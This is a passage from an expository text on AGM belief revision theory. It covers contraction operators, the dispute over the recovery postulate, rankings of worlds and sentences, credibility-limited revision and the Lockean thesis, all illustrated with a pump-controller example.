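The flaw in maxichoice appears when a third atomic sentence is added, though with only two it looks sensible. Let r be "the inspector has called today", on which the controller has no opinion. Each remainder corresponds to the worlds the controller already considers possible plus exactly one world in which the pump is off. There are now four remainders, because in the added world water may or may not be flowing and the inspector may or may not have called. A controller that trusts its meter should select the two remainders whose added world has water flowing. Their intersection is Cn({q}), which leaves the controller with no opinion about the inspector. This selection lies between the extremes of choosing one remainder and choosing all four.

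### How the extremes fail

A maxichoice controller has to choose between those two remainders. One contains p∨r, "the pump is on or the inspector has called", and the other contains p∨¬r, "the pump is on or the inspector has not called". The controller has no reason to prefer either. Fermé gives a similar case, in which someone believes it is four o'clock and then finds that their watch has stopped. Under maxichoice they must keep believing either "it is four o'clock or there is life after death" or "it is four o'clock or there is no life after death".

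These leftover beliefs cause problems during revision. If the controller kept p∨r and then learns that the pump is off, it concludes that the inspector has called. The same argument works for any sentence in place of r, so the controller ends up believing either that sentence or its negation, as Alchourrón and Makinson found in 1982.

Full meet contraction has the opposite problem and removes too much. It keeps only the old beliefs that follow from ¬p, so K÷p = K ∩ Cn(¬p). In the pump example only p→q survives, because "the pump is off" implies it. The controller loses its meter reading just because it doubted a light. When it then learns that the pump is off, the surviving belief adds nothing, so the revision is amnesic.

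Full meet contraction nevertheless satisfies all eight postulates. *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) defines it in terms of worlds, treating every world outside K as equally plausible. A contraction that produces belief sets satisfies recovery exactly when it always keeps at least what full meet contraction would keep.

### The representation theorem of 1985

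Alchourrón and colleagues proved that an operation satisfies the six basic postulates if and only if it is a partial meet contraction.

First, take any partial meet contraction. Each remainder is a belief set that does not imply p, and so is whatever several remainders have in common, which gives closure, success and inclusion. Vacuity and extensionality follow quickly from the definition. Recovery needs an argument, which Alchourrón and Makinson had published for maxichoice contraction in 1982 and which Olsson, in *Recovering From Tennant's Attack on Recovery*, sets out again:

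1. Take any q in K. Since K is closed, it also contains p→q.
2. Suppose some remainder lacks p→q. Remainders are as large as possible, so adding p→q to this one would make it imply p.
3. But ¬p implies p→q. Adding ¬p to the remainder would therefore also make it imply p.
4. A set that implies p even with ¬p added implies p by itself, and no remainder does that. So every remainder contains p→q.

The remainders in any selection therefore all contain p→q, so adding p brings back q. The philosopher Neil Tennant claimed in 1997 that this proof was mistaken. According to Olsson, Tennant had overlooked that a maxichoice contraction yields a remainder, which justifies the second step.

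For the other direction, suppose that an operation ÷ satisfies the six postulates, that K contains p, and that p is not a tautology. By inclusion, K÷p allows every world that K allows and perhaps some more. By recovery, p is false in every additional world, since adding p to K÷p has to lead back to K. By success, there is at least one additional world. Each of these worlds corresponds to one remainder, so we can let γ select exactly those remainders, and their intersection is K÷p. Extensionality ensures that γ selects the same remainders for equivalent sentences.

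This direction also gives a simple picture of AGM contraction. To give up p, a reasoner adds one or more worlds where p is false, and no others, to the set of worlds it considers possible.

According to a second theorem in the paper, an operation satisfies all eight postulates, basic and supplementary, if and only if it is a partial meet contraction with a transitively relational selection function. Such a function always picks the best remainders according to one fixed, transitive preference relation. The choices of the controller that kept q in one case and dropped it in the other do not follow any such relation.

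Researchers still use these postulates to test whether a contraction is rational, including in logics that the 1985 paper did not consider. *Constructive Preference Relations* (2026) applies them to linear temporal logic, which engineers use to describe how a system behaves over time. It calls a contraction "rational" if it satisfies the basic six postulates and "fully rational" if it satisfies all eight. To give up a formula, the reasoner adds the most plausible courses of events that violate it, much as the controller adds worlds in which the pump is off.

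### Recovery and its counterexamples

Gärdenfors and his co-authors regarded recovery as a way of keeping losses small. Recovery alone does not ensure this, because it is satisfied both by maxichoice contraction, which loses very little, and by full meet contraction, which loses nearly everything. Tennant criticized AGM for this. Olsson replies that the 1985 paper had already stressed the point, and that recovery may still be necessary for keeping losses small.

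The most disputed question about the postulates has been whether recovery is necessary. Recovery implies that after giving up p, a reasoner still believes "if p, then q" for every q it used to believe, as step 4 of the proof shows.

Sometimes we want old beliefs to return when a removed belief is added back. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson describes somebody who believes they have their latchkey but does not find it in the usual pocket. They stop believing that they have it, without concluding that it is lost. Half a second later they find the key, and their old beliefs return.

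Hansson also constructed the best-known counterexamples. In one, a reader learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son (s) and a daughter (d). A knowledgeable friend then says that the book is a historical novel, so the reader gives up the belief that she had a child (s∨d). Later a reliable source reports that Cleopatra did have a child. The reader should now believe only that, but under recovery they must again believe that she had both a son and a daughter.

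Choosing a different selection function does not help here. If s and d are the only atomic sentences, there is just one world in which Cleopatra had no child, and therefore one remainder, Cn({s↔d}). The reader must still believe "both or neither", and on learning that she had a child, concludes "both".

In Hansson's other example, somebody believes that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. When they give up the belief that he is a criminal, they must also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Then they learn that George is a shoplifter, and so a criminal. Since they have kept the belief "if George is a criminal, he is a mass murderer", they again believe that he is a mass murderer. Fermé gives a version with numbers, in which someone gives up the beliefs that x is divisible by 2 and by 6, then learns that x is divisible by 8, and concludes that it is divisible by 24.

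Niederée showed in 1991 that recovery can link beliefs that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose the controller, which believes that the pump is on, gives up "the pump is on or the inspector has called" and then learns that the inspector has called. By recovery, it must again believe that the pump is on.

Isaac Levi objected to recovery on more general grounds. In one of his cases, a person believes that somebody tossed a coin and that it landed heads. The person comes to doubt the toss, and so also gives up the belief about heads. If they later become convinced that the toss took place, recovery requires them to believe again that the coin landed heads. Levi argued that some information has no value, so a reasoner loses nothing worthwhile by discarding it. "If somebody tossed the coin, it landed heads" explains nothing and would be useless in further inquiry.

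Levi therefore proposed to minimise the loss of valuable information instead of information as such. His construction selects from a wider range of sets than the remainders, so the reasoner can add worlds in which p is true along with those in which p is false. The person with the coin can add both the possibility that nobody tossed it and the possibility that it landed tails. If they later believe again that the coin was tossed, they have no view on how it landed.

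### Makinson's reply

Makinson defended recovery in 1997. According to Fermé, he argued that the counterexamples depend on information about why somebody holds a belief. The reader believes that Cleopatra had a son only because the book says so. We use this fact to judge what they should do after finding out that the book is a novel, but a belief set does not contain it. The objection does not apply to a "naked" theory, Makinson's term for a set of sentences without any such structure of reasons.

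Hansson replied that people's actual beliefs always come with reasons, and that it is hard or impossible to have intuitions about examples that leave the reasons out. The lack of counterexamples to recovery among naked theories is therefore unsurprising, since there seem to be no confirming examples there either.

Hansson's reply seems right, and it applies to his own latchkey case. Someone who finds the key again also expects to get into the house, because they doubted only where the key was, not whether it fit the lock. In the Cleopatra case, by contrast, the friend's remark discredited the source of both beliefs. Recovery gives the right result exactly when the reasoner's grounds for "if p, then q" survive the doubt about p. So Makinson has correctly identified what the counterexamples rely on, but this doesn't make recovery a good rule for people whose beliefs rest on reasons.

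One can also defend recovery by reading contraction differently. In *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023), Bonanno interprets contraction by p in terms of what the reasoner believes would be the case if p were false. Recovery is entirely natural on this reading, though Bonanno allows that it is more questionable when contraction represents an actual change of mind. Gärdenfors's test for explanations, in which the controller imagines not knowing that water is flowing, is this kind of supposition. The controller has learned nothing that discredits a source, so it may as well keep all its conditional beliefs. Olsson, who defends recovery against Tennant, has likewise come to doubt AGM as a theory of belief revision rather than of counterfactual reasoning.

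### Contraction without recovery

Critics first tried to replace recovery with something weaker. Hansson's core-retainment lets a reasoner drop a belief q only if q contributes to K's implying p, meaning that some subset of K doesn't imply p but does once q is added. For belief sets, this condition still leads to recovery. By the argument in the proof above, p→q never contributes to a derivation of p, so the reasoner may never drop it. Fermé, Garapa and colleagues (2024), in *Relevance, recovery and recuperation*, list two further substitutes that are equivalent to recovery given the other basic postulates. *Paraconsistent Belief Revision* (2024) mentions the name "pertinacity of recovery" for this phenomenon.

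The alternative is to drop recovery. Makinson (1987), in *On the status of the postulate of recovery*, called any operation that satisfies the other five basic postulates a withdrawal. He found that for every withdrawal, exactly one AGM contraction leads to the same revisions under Levi's definition. Of all the withdrawals that lead to those revisions, it removes the least. In the picture of worlds, a withdrawal by p can add some worlds in which p is true, which an AGM contraction cannot do. A reasoner that then accepts ¬p rules out all of those worlds anyway. The dispute over recovery therefore matters only when a reasoner gives up a belief without at once accepting the opposite.

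The forgetful operation described earlier is also a withdrawal, so another limit has to replace recovery. Rott and Pagnucco (1997), in *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)*, start from the principle that a reasoner should treat equally plausible possibilities alike and more plausible ones no worse than less plausible ones. They point out that AGM follows this principle only among the worlds in which p is false. Their severe withdrawal applies it to all worlds. To give up p, the reasoner finds the most plausible worlds in which p is false and admits every world at least as plausible as these, whether or not p is true in it. Levi independently arrived at the same operation, which he called mild contraction.

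Severe withdrawal can handle the Cleopatra example. If the reader finds it at least as plausible that she had only a son, or only a daughter, as that she had no children, then giving up s∨d leaves all four worlds possible. When the reader later learns that she had a child, they believe only that, and not that she had both a son and a daughter.

Severe withdrawal does badly with the pump. Suppose the controller trusts its flow meter more than its light, and so ranks the worlds pq, ¬pq, p¬q, ¬p¬q from most to least plausible. If it doubts the light and gives up p, it admits ¬pq and keeps q, as it should. If it doubts the meter instead and gives up q, the most plausible world without water is p¬q. Severe withdrawal admits that world and also ¬pq, which ranks above it. The controller is left with p∨q and loses its belief that the pump is on, although it never doubted the light. AGM contraction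 would admit only p¬q and keep p.

This happens with any two beliefs that are not tautologies. Either giving up p forces the reasoner to give up q, or giving up q forces it to give up p, a property that Hansson called expulsiveness. It arises because the most plausible worlds in which p is false and the most plausible worlds in which q is false are in a single ranking, and the reasoner cannot admit the less plausible group without also admitting the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a scholar who believes that her car is in front of the house and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest*. She should be able to give up either belief and keep the other. Rott and Pagnucco accept that expulsiveness is undesirable and call it "the bitter pill we have to swallow" for the sake of their principles. That seems a serious drawback, since the principles were supposed to describe what a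 sensible reasoner does.

Sten Lindström and Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested that a reasonable contraction should lie somewhere between AGM contraction and severe withdrawal. Fermé and colleagues develop one such operation, ring withdrawal, which adds only the worlds exactly as plausible as the most plausible worlds in which p is false. In the pump example, the controller keeps p when it gives up q and keeps q when it gives up p, so ring withdrawal avoids expulsiveness. They prove that ring withdrawal satisfies all the AGM postulates except recovery.

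Ring withdrawal gives the right answer in the Cleopatra example only if the reader considers a single child exactly as plausible as none. If the reader considers a single child more plausible than none, ring withdrawal admits only the childless world, and the belief "both or neither" remains, as it does under AGM. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the search for a plausible contraction on belief sets without recovery as an open problem, and ring withdrawal does not seem to settle it.

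### Two readers with the same beliefs

The problem comes from the belief set. A second reader might have read the same novel but also know, from a separate and reliable source, that if Cleopatra had any children they were one pair of twins, a boy and a girl. As far as s and d are concerned, the two readers have the same belief set, Cn({s, d}). Both now learn that the book is fiction and give up s∨d. The first should have no view about her children, while the second should still believe "both or neither". Recovery requires both readers to keep that belief, which is right only for the second.

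AGM could leave such a difference to the ranking for the controller's belief about the water, but not for the two readers, because they have only one remainder to choose from. Without the recovery postulate, a ranking can distinguish them. Under severe withdrawal, the first reader would rank the worlds with a single child at least as high as the childless one, and the second would rank them below it. But the ranking then has to encode which beliefs came from which source, and severe withdrawal also requires accepting expulsiveness.

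A belief base can record the difference. The first reader's base is {s, d}, and giving up s∨d empties it. The second reader's base also contains s↔d, which remains. Contraction of belief bases does not always satisfy recovery.

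## Accepting a belief that contradicts others: revision

The controller can now deal with the message it received at the start, that the pump is off. By Levi's rule, it first gives up p and then adds ¬p. For news p in general, the rule reads:

K\*p = (K÷¬p)+p

Logicians call this the Levi identity. The two steps cannot be swapped, since adding ¬p first would leave the controller with the inconsistent belief set.

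The Harper identity runs the other way, from revision to contraction, and keeps the beliefs that would survive accepting ¬p:

K÷p = K ∩ K\*¬p

If a contraction satisfies the six basic postulates, using the Levi identity to build a revision from it and then applying the Harper identity to that revision gives back the original contraction. To see why, suppose q is in both K and K\*¬p, which is (K÷p)+¬p. Then K÷p contains ¬p→q. By recovery it also contains p→q, and the two together imply q, so q is in K÷p.

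The argument depends on the recovery postulate. If we start from a severe withdrawal instead, the Harper identity gives the AGM contraction that leads to the same revisions. This contraction keeps beliefs that the withdrawal removed.

### The eight postulates

As with contraction, p and q in the postulates stand for any two sentences. The first six are the basic ones:

- Closure: K\*p = Cn(K\*p). The result is a belief set.
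- Success: p ∈ K\*p. The reasoner believes the news.
- Inclusion: K\*p ⊆ K+p. It believes nothing beyond what follows from its old beliefs and the news.
- Vacuity: if ¬p ∉ K, then K\*p = K+p. If the news is compatible with its beliefs, it adds the news and removes nothing.
- Consistency: if p is consistent, so is K\*p.
- Extensionality: if p and q are logically equivalent, then K\*p = K\*q.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an operation satisfies these six exactly when the Levi identity yields it from a partial meet contraction. They ask little of a reasoner whose beliefs the news contradicts. In that case K+p is the whole language, so inclusion holds whatever the reasoner does, and vacuity doesn't apply. The two supplementary postulates add more:

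- Superexpansion: K\*(p∧q) ⊆ (K\*p)+q.
- Subexpansion: if ¬q ∉ K\*p, then (K\*p)+q ⊆ K\*(p∧q).

Together, the superexpansion and subexpansion postulates require that if q is compatible with what the reasoner would believe after learning p, revising by "p and q" gives the same beliefs as revising by p and then adding q. Camargo (2026) points out in *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* that these postulates reduce to inclusion and vacuity when p is a tautology. Under the Levi identity, they also match the supplementary postulates for contraction, with superexpansion holding exactly when conjunctive overlap does and subexpansion exactly when conjunctive inclusion does.

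They make the reasoner's choices fit together across different messages. A diner who picks fish from a menu of fish, lamb and pasta should still pick fish when the kitchen runs out of lamb. Suppose the controller learns that "the pump is on and water is flowing" is false, and concludes that the pump is off and water is flowing. If it had instead learned that the pump is off, it would have concluded that no water is flowing. The second message rules out only one more possibility than the first, that the pump is on without water flowing, and the controller had not chosen that possibility. The six basic postulates allow this pair of responses, but subexpansion excludes it.

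In a language with two atoms, we can count how much the supplementary postulates exclude. K = Cn({p, q}) allows only the world pq, so any message that contradicts K leaves one, two or three of the other worlds as candidates. Three messages leave two candidates, and the reasoner can respond to each in three ways, by keeping either candidate or both. One message leaves all three candidates and allows seven responses. The basic postulates therefore permit 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 ways of revising K. All eight postulates together permit 13, the number of ways to rank three worlds with ties allowed.

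### Ranking the worlds

The match between the two numbers is an instance of a theorem that Adam Grove proved in 1988. Grove placed the worlds compatible with K at the centre of a system of nested spheres, like those David Lewis had used for counterfactual conditionals. Each larger sphere adds worlds that the reasoner finds less plausible. To revise by p, the reasoner finds the smallest sphere that contains a world where p is true and keeps the p-worlds in it. A plausibility order contains the same information. It ranks all the worlds, with ties allowed and the worlds compatible with K first, and the reasoner revises by moving to the most plausible p-worlds.

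Suppose the controller trusts its flow meter more than its indicator light, and finds it hardest to believe that the pump could run without moving water. It ranks the worlds like this:

| World | Rank |
|---|---|
| pq: pump on, water flowing | 0 |
| ¬pq: pump off, water flowing | 1 |
| ¬p¬q: pump off, no water | 2 |
| p¬q: pump on, no water | 3 |

The ranking used for severe withdrawal had the last two worlds in the opposite order. When the controller learns that the pump is off, it can move to ¬pq at rank 1 or ¬p¬q at rank 2. It moves to ¬pq and so keeps its belief that water is flowing. When it learns instead that no water is flowing, it can move to ¬p¬q at rank 2 or p¬q at rank 3. It moves to ¬p¬q and gives up its belief that the pump is on. Only the order of the ranks matters here, so ranks of 0, 5, 6 and 100 would give the same revisions.

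Grove proved that the revisions built from systems of spheres are exactly those that satisfy all eight postulates. It is easy to check that revisions built this way satisfy the postulates. For example, if some of the most plausible p-worlds are also q-worlds, then those worlds are the most plausible p∧q-worlds, which gives superexpansion and subexpansion.

In the other direction, take a reasoner that satisfies the postulates, and assume for simplicity that its language has finitely many atoms. To compare two worlds u and v, tell it that the actual world is one of the two and see which it allows. These comparisons have to be transitive if they are to form a ranking. Suppose it allows u in the choice between u and v, and v in the choice between v and w. Now tell it that the actual world is u, v or w:

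1. If it allowed v but not u, the supplementary postulates would make it reject u when choosing between u and v. It did not.
2. If it allowed only w, they would make it reject v when choosing between v and w. It did not do that either.
3. So it allows u. By the same postulates it also allows u in the choice between u and w.

The belief set does not determine the ranking, as *Belief Revision: A Critique* emphasises. If the controller swapped the ranks of ¬pq and ¬p¬q, its current beliefs would not change, but on learning that the pump is off it would conclude that the water has stopped too.

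### Ranking the sentences

Gärdenfors and Makinson used a ranking of sentences instead. Write x ≤ y when y is at least as entrenched as x, meaning that the reasoner is at least as reluctant to give up y. They set five conditions:

- Transitivity: if x ≤ y and y ≤ z, then x ≤ z.
- Dominance: if x implies y, then x ≤ y. The reasoner cannot give up y and keep x, so y cannot be the easier one to give up.
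- Conjunctiveness: x ≤ x∧y or y ≤ x∧y. To give up a conjunction, it is enough to give up one of its parts.
- Minimality: if K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly the least entrenched ones.
- Maximality: only tautologies are most entrenched.

Dominance and conjunctiveness together imply that a conjunction is exactly as entrenched as its less entrenched part. A conjunction can, however, be less probable than either of its parts. If two independent sentences each have probability 0.9, their conjunction has probability 0.81.

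We can read a suitable entrenchment off the ranking of worlds. A sentence is as entrenched as the most plausible world in which it is false. For the eight sentences in the controller's belief set this gives:

| Sentence | False in | Entrenchment |
|---|---|---|
| p | ¬pq, ¬p¬q | 1 |
| p∧q | ¬pq, ¬p¬q, p¬q | 1 |
| q→p | ¬pq | 1 |
| p↔q | ¬pq, p¬q | 1 |
| q | ¬p¬q, p¬q | 2 |
| p∨q | ¬p¬q | 2 |
| p→q | p¬q | 3 |
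| Tautology | none | above all the others |

Every sentence outside K is false in pq and has entrenchment 0. Camargo interprets such ranks as degrees of conviction, since a reasoner is more confident of a sentence that stays true even in quite implausible worlds.

In contraction, a belief y survives giving up x exactly when x < x∨y, unless x is a tautology, in which case nothing changes. The rule uses the disjunction because of recovery. A contraction by x always keeps x→y, which together with x∨y implies y, so y survives if x∨y does. The contraction keeps x∨y exactly when that sentence is more entrenched than x. Applying the Levi identity to this rule gives the rule for revision. After accepting a consistent sentence x, the reasoner believes y exactly when "if x, then y" is more entrenched than "not x".

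In the pump example, this test gives the same answers as the ranking of worlds. Suppose the controller learns ¬p, which contradicts its belief p, with entrenchment 1. "If the pump is off, water is flowing" is equivalent to p∨q, which has entrenchment 2, so the controller still believes that water is flowing. Suppose instead that it learns ¬q, which contradicts its belief q, with entrenchment 2. "If no water is flowing, the pump is on" is also equivalent to p∨q, which is no more entrenched than q, so the controller gives up p. "If no water is flowing, the pump is off" is equivalent to p→q, which has entrenchment 3, so the controller concludes that the pump is off.

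The two constructions agree for every input and every ranking, because each corresponds exactly to the eight postulates. Gärdenfors and Makinson proved this correspondence for entrenchment in 1988. A reasoner's entrenchment can also be seen in its behaviour. It holds x more firmly than y if it would keep x and give up y when it had to stop believing that both are true.

### Where the ordering comes from

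The postulates require the reasoner to have an ordering but don't specify which one. Gärdenfors suggested that a belief is more entrenched the more useful it is in inquiry and deliberation. Laws of nature, for instance, explain more than single facts do, so a reasoner should usually keep the laws. This criterion would support the controller's high rating of "if the pump is on, water is flowing", but it helps less in choosing between a meter and a light.

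John Pollock and Anthony Gillies think it is a mistake to start from postulates. In *Belief Revision* they favour deriving an account of revision from a concrete theory of how a reasoner's arguments support its beliefs. For example, the controller is right to find ¬pq more plausible than ¬p¬q only if it read q off a meter instead of inferring it from p. On this view the ranking summarises the reasons but cannot replace them, which seems right for most real beliefs. The view is compatible with the theorems, since a ranking based on reasons is still a ranking.

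Doyle (1991) argued in *Rational Belief Revision* that reasons seldom produce a complete ranking of beliefs, which is a different problem. We prefer one belief to another because it is more specific, more recent, longer established, more probable, or comes from a higher authority. Each criterion leaves many pairs of beliefs unranked, and the criteria can conflict with each other. If we expect Quakers to be pacifists and Republicans not to be, these expectations conflict for Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Preferring the more specific rule doesn't help because neither group includes the other.

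Combining the criteria is harder than it looks. Suppose the controller learns that the pump and the water are not both on, and three criteria rank its candidates as follows:

| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recency | ¬pq | ¬p¬q | p¬q |
| Authority | ¬p¬q | p¬q | ¬pq |
| Specificity | p¬q | ¬pq | ¬p¬q |

Two criteria out of three favour ¬pq over ¬p¬q, two favour ¬p¬q over p¬q, and two favour p¬q over ¬pq. Majority voting therefore goes round in a circle and has no winner. Doyle and Michael Wellman proved a general result of this kind by adapting Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting. They wanted a method of combining criteria that meets five conditions:

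1. It accepts any set of criteria, including partial ones, and returns a transitive ranking.
2. If some criterion prefers one alternative to another and none prefers the reverse, so does the result.
3. The comparison of two alternatives depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
4. No single criterion always gets its way.
5. If any criterion compares two alternatives, so does the result.

With more than two alternatives, no method meets all five conditions. Doyle concluded that anyone who needs a complete ranking will generally have to build it by hand, for instance by applying the criteria in a fixed order and using each one only for cases the earlier ones left open. The lawyers' maxims are only partly ordered in this way.

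An engineer who knows the pump can still rank four worlds sensibly, but the theorem rules out a general method for doing so, and a knowledge base with twenty atomic sentences has over a million worlds to rank. Doyle mentioned one way out. The preferences that matter in practice may all turn out to have some special form for which a good method might exist, though he did not claim to have found such a form.

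Doyle also disagreed with AGM about ties. Under AGM, if two of the controller's beliefs are equally entrenched and it has to drop at least one, it drops both. Doyle contrasted this with a rational consumer, who can take either of two equally good options, and concluded that several revisions may be equally correct. But he recognised that always picking one remainder brings back the flaw of maxichoice contraction. For belief sets, that seems a good reason to suspend judgement.

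Another response is to weaken the requirements on the ranking. Booth and Varzinczak (2026), in *Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision*, give each world an interval of plausibility instead of a single rank. The reasoner rejects a candidate only if another candidate's interval lies entirely below its own. Suppose pq has the interval 0–0, ¬pq 1–2, ¬p¬q 2–3 and p¬q 3–4. The controller then cannot rank ¬pq against ¬p¬q, or ¬p¬q against p¬q, but it finds ¬pq more plausible than p¬q. No ranking with ties can represent this, because ties are transitive.

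These revisions can violate subexpansion. If this controller learns that the pump and the water are not both on, it rejects p¬q and believes that the pump is off. Adding that no water is flowing would not change this belief. But if it learns only that no water is flowing, it cannot choose between ¬p¬q and p¬q, so it has no view on the pump. This behaviour seems reasonable. The controller rejected p¬q in the first case only because ¬pq was clearly better, and learning that no water is flowing rules out ¬pq. Booth and Varzinczak prove that a list of postulates without subexpansion or vacuity characterises these revisions exactly. They also show how to restore vacuity by ranking the worlds compatible with K strictly first, as this controller does.

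### Whether the reasoner must accept the news

The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls success the most controversial of the basic postulates. A reasoner that satisfies it must believe everything if told a contradiction, and must accept any consistent report, however implausible. A controller that accepted readings from every faulty sensor would be useless.

Sven Ove Hansson and three colleagues proposed credibility-limited revision in 2001. The reasoner has a set C of sentences that it considers credible. If a new sentence is in C, the reasoner revises K by it in the usual way. Otherwise it leaves K unchanged. Natural conditions on C include that everything the reasoner already believes is credible, and that a disjunction is credible only if at least one of its parts is.

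A further condition is that whatever follows from a credible sentence is also credible, so a reasoner that rejects a sentence must also reject every stronger one. Booth and Varzinczak give a counterexample in which somebody hears "My five-year-old nephew had lunch with King Charles today" and doesn't believe it, but would if they also heard that the king had visited a local school that day. The longer message implies the shorter one, yet only the longer one is credible. Booth and Varzinczak replace the condition with a weaker one, that if two sentences are credible then so is their disjunction.

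To model this, they weaken the ordering again and let some intervals have an upper end below their lower end. A world with such an interval is dissonant, meaning the reasoner cannot settle on it. In the simplest case, the construction amounts to an ordinary ranking in which the reasoner marks certain ranks as impossible. If the most plausible worlds in which the news is true have a marked rank, the reasoner rejects the news.

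Suppose the world in which water flows with the pump off, at rank 1 of the controller's ranking, is marked as not credible. If a message states that the pump is off, the lowest-ranked world in which the message is true is ¬pq. That world is marked, so the controller ignores the message and keeps K. If the message states that the pump is off and no water is flowing, the lowest-ranked such world is ¬p¬q, at rank 2, and the controller accepts the message. The second message contradicts more of the controller's beliefs than the first, but it also explains what must be wrong with the meter. Booth and Varzinczak prove that, given their weaker conditions on C and a condition that ties C to the revision, revisions of this kind are exactly the credibility-limited ones that use an AGM revision for credible news.

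A defender of the success postulate can say that the theory only covers news the reasoner has already decided to accept. Camargo notes that an AGM revision by p records p itself, not the fact that somebody reported p. A cautious designer could therefore have the controller revise by "the light shows that the pump is off", which it can safely accept, and decide separately whether the light is right. The postulate still holds, but that decision, which is the difficult part, is outside the theory. Credibility-limited revision includes it, but only as a set C that somebody has to supply.

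### Belief as high probability

Vacuity implies that a reasoner keeps every belief in K when new information is compatible with K. This consequence, usually called preservation, fails under the Lockean thesis, the view that believing something means finding it probable enough. In the simplest form of the thesis, a reasoner believes exactly those sentences whose probability reaches some threshold t.

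Suppose the controller's threshold is 0.75. It is interested in whether water is flowing (q) and whether a repair crew is working on the line (e), and it considers ten equally likely cases:

| | Crew at work | No crew |
|---|---|---|
| Water flowing | 3 | 5 |
| No water | 2 | 0 |

The probability of q is 0.8, so the controller believes that water is flowing. The probability of e is 0.5, so it has no belief about whether a crew is at work. It then learns that a crew is at work, which is true in both cases without water but in only three of the eight with water. The probability of q falls to 3/5, or 0.6, and the controller stops believing q, although preservation requires it to keep q because e is compatible with everything it believed.

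Before the news, the controller believes only q and its consequences. Afterwards it believes e and its consequences. Both belief sets are consistent, so the example does not depend on the familiar objection that probable sentences can be jointly inconsistent.

In *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, Shear and Fitelson (2018) found that if the reasoner's beliefs are consistent and contain all their consequences, such a conflict can arise only when the threshold is between about 0.618 and 1. To derive the lower bound, which is the inverse of the golden ratio, suppose that a reasoner believes x, does not believe ¬e, learns e, and stops believing x.

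1. It did not believe e beforehand. Otherwise it would also have believed x∧e, with probability at least t, and x would have kept a probability of at least t given e. So P(e) < t.
2. It stops believing x, so P(x given e) < t. Multiplying the two gives P(x∧e) < t².
3. It did not believe "if e, then not x", because together with x this implies ¬e. The probability of that conditional is 1 − P(x∧e), so 1 − P(x∧e) < t, or P(x∧e) > 1 − t.
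4. Therefore 1 − t < t², which is true only if t is above 0.618.

Shear and Fitelson infer that at thresholds up to this bound, a reasoner whose beliefs form a consistent belief set satisfies all six basic postulates. That seems too strong when the news contradicts its beliefs. Suppose the threshold is 0.6, pq has probability 0.7 and each of the other three worlds has probability 0.1. The controller's beliefs are then exactly Cn({p, q}). If it learns that the pump and the water are not both on, each of the three remaining worlds gets probability one third. It now believes that the pump is off, that no water is flowing, and that exactly one of the two is on, each with probability two thirds. These cannot all be true, so the consistency postulate fails. The result still holds for news compatible with the reasoner's beliefs, which is the case preservation covers.

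A low threshold also causes trouble if the reasoner's beliefs are not closed under consequence. Suppose x and e each have probability 0.6, and the probability that both are true is 0.2. With a threshold of 0.6, the reasoner believes x and believes e. If it then learns e, which it already believed, the probability of x falls to one third and it comes to believe ¬x. Shear and Fitelson prove that this cannot happen with a threshold above 0.618. *Belief Revision from Probability* (2023) gives the same bound, and finds that threshold belief satisfies only one of the paper's five principles about compatible news, all of which are valid in AGM.

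One way to keep both probability and AGM is Hannes Leitgeb's proposal that a reasoner should believe only what would remain more probable than not after any compatible news. The belief about the water passes this test, because the worst such news leaves its probability at 0.6. A controller following his proposal may therefore keep the belief, but only if it lowers its threshold from 0.75 to 0.6 or less when it revises. *Probabilistically stable revision and comparative probability* (2025) objects that it is unclear why such a shift would be rational unless one already accepts the AGM postulates.

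Another approach, used in *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025), is to raise the probability of the news only to the threshold instead of to 1. The belief about the water is still lost, because raising e from 0.5 to 0.75 lowers q from 0.8 to 0.7, which is below the threshold.

Whether the controller ought to keep the belief depends on how bad errors are. Shear and Fitelson use a result by Kevin Dorst that derives the threshold from the value of true beliefs and the penalty for false ones. If a true belief earns 1 point and a false one loses 3, a belief is worth having when its probability is at least 3/(1+3) = 0.75. The belief about the water is worth 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points on average at a probability of 0.8, but 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points at 0.6. Shear and Fitelson conclude that AGM is the riskier policy, because the AGM reasoner ends up with strictly more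 beliefs whenever the two methods disagree over compatible news and the threshold method leaves a consistent belief set.

The usual defence is that AGM describes full belief, which means certainty. Gärdenfors defended the theory this way, and in 1986 he proved that a reasoner who believes exactly what has probability 1 satisfies all six basic postulates for any news with positive probability. Preservation holds because such news cannot make a certainty less than certain. On this reading, the controller that gives q a probability of 0.8 doesn't fully believe q, so the crew example isn't a counterexample. This also fits Levi's view that a full belief leaves the reasoner no serious possibility of error.

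The defence is coherent, but it has two drawbacks. First, if the reasoner is certain of its beliefs, news that contradicts them has probability 0, and the ordinary rule for updating probabilities is undefined. Covering that case requires taking conditional probabilities as basic, which amounts to adding something like a plausibility order. Second, few beliefs warrant certainty. The controller's beliefs come from a meter and a light, and it has reason to doubt both. It can still treat its beliefs as certain until something contradicts them, as most knowledge bases do with their stored sentences, but then it will ignore evidence that merely makes them less likely.

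## Conditionals and default reasoning

The controller's ranking of worlds also determines which sentences of the form "if p, then q" it should accept. It trusts its flow meter more than its indicator light, so if it learned that the pump is off, it would still believe that water is flowing. It should therefore accept "if the pump is off, water is flowing" even now, while it believes that the pump is on. This is the Ramsey test, which goes back to a footnote by Frank Ramsey. Robert Stalnaker gave it its modern form in 1968, extending it to cases where the reasoner believes that p is false. In AGM's notation it reads:

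p > q ∈ K if and only if q ∈ K\*p

The material conditional → cannot replace >. A sentence p → q is true whenever p is false, so a controller that believes the pump is on also believes "the pump is off → the moon is made of cheese". It rejects "the pump is off > the moon is made of cheese", because learning that the pump is off would not lead it to believe that the moon is made of cheese.

The Ramsey test suits some conditionals better than others. The controller may accept "if the pump is off, water is flowing" because it trusts its meter, and "if somebody switched the pump off, the water would stop" because it knows how the pipe works. Lindström's *The Ramsey Test and the Indexicality of Conditionals* applies the test only to conditionals of the first sort, which express how a reasoner would change its mind, and not to those of the second, which make claims about the world.

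### What Gärdenfors hoped for

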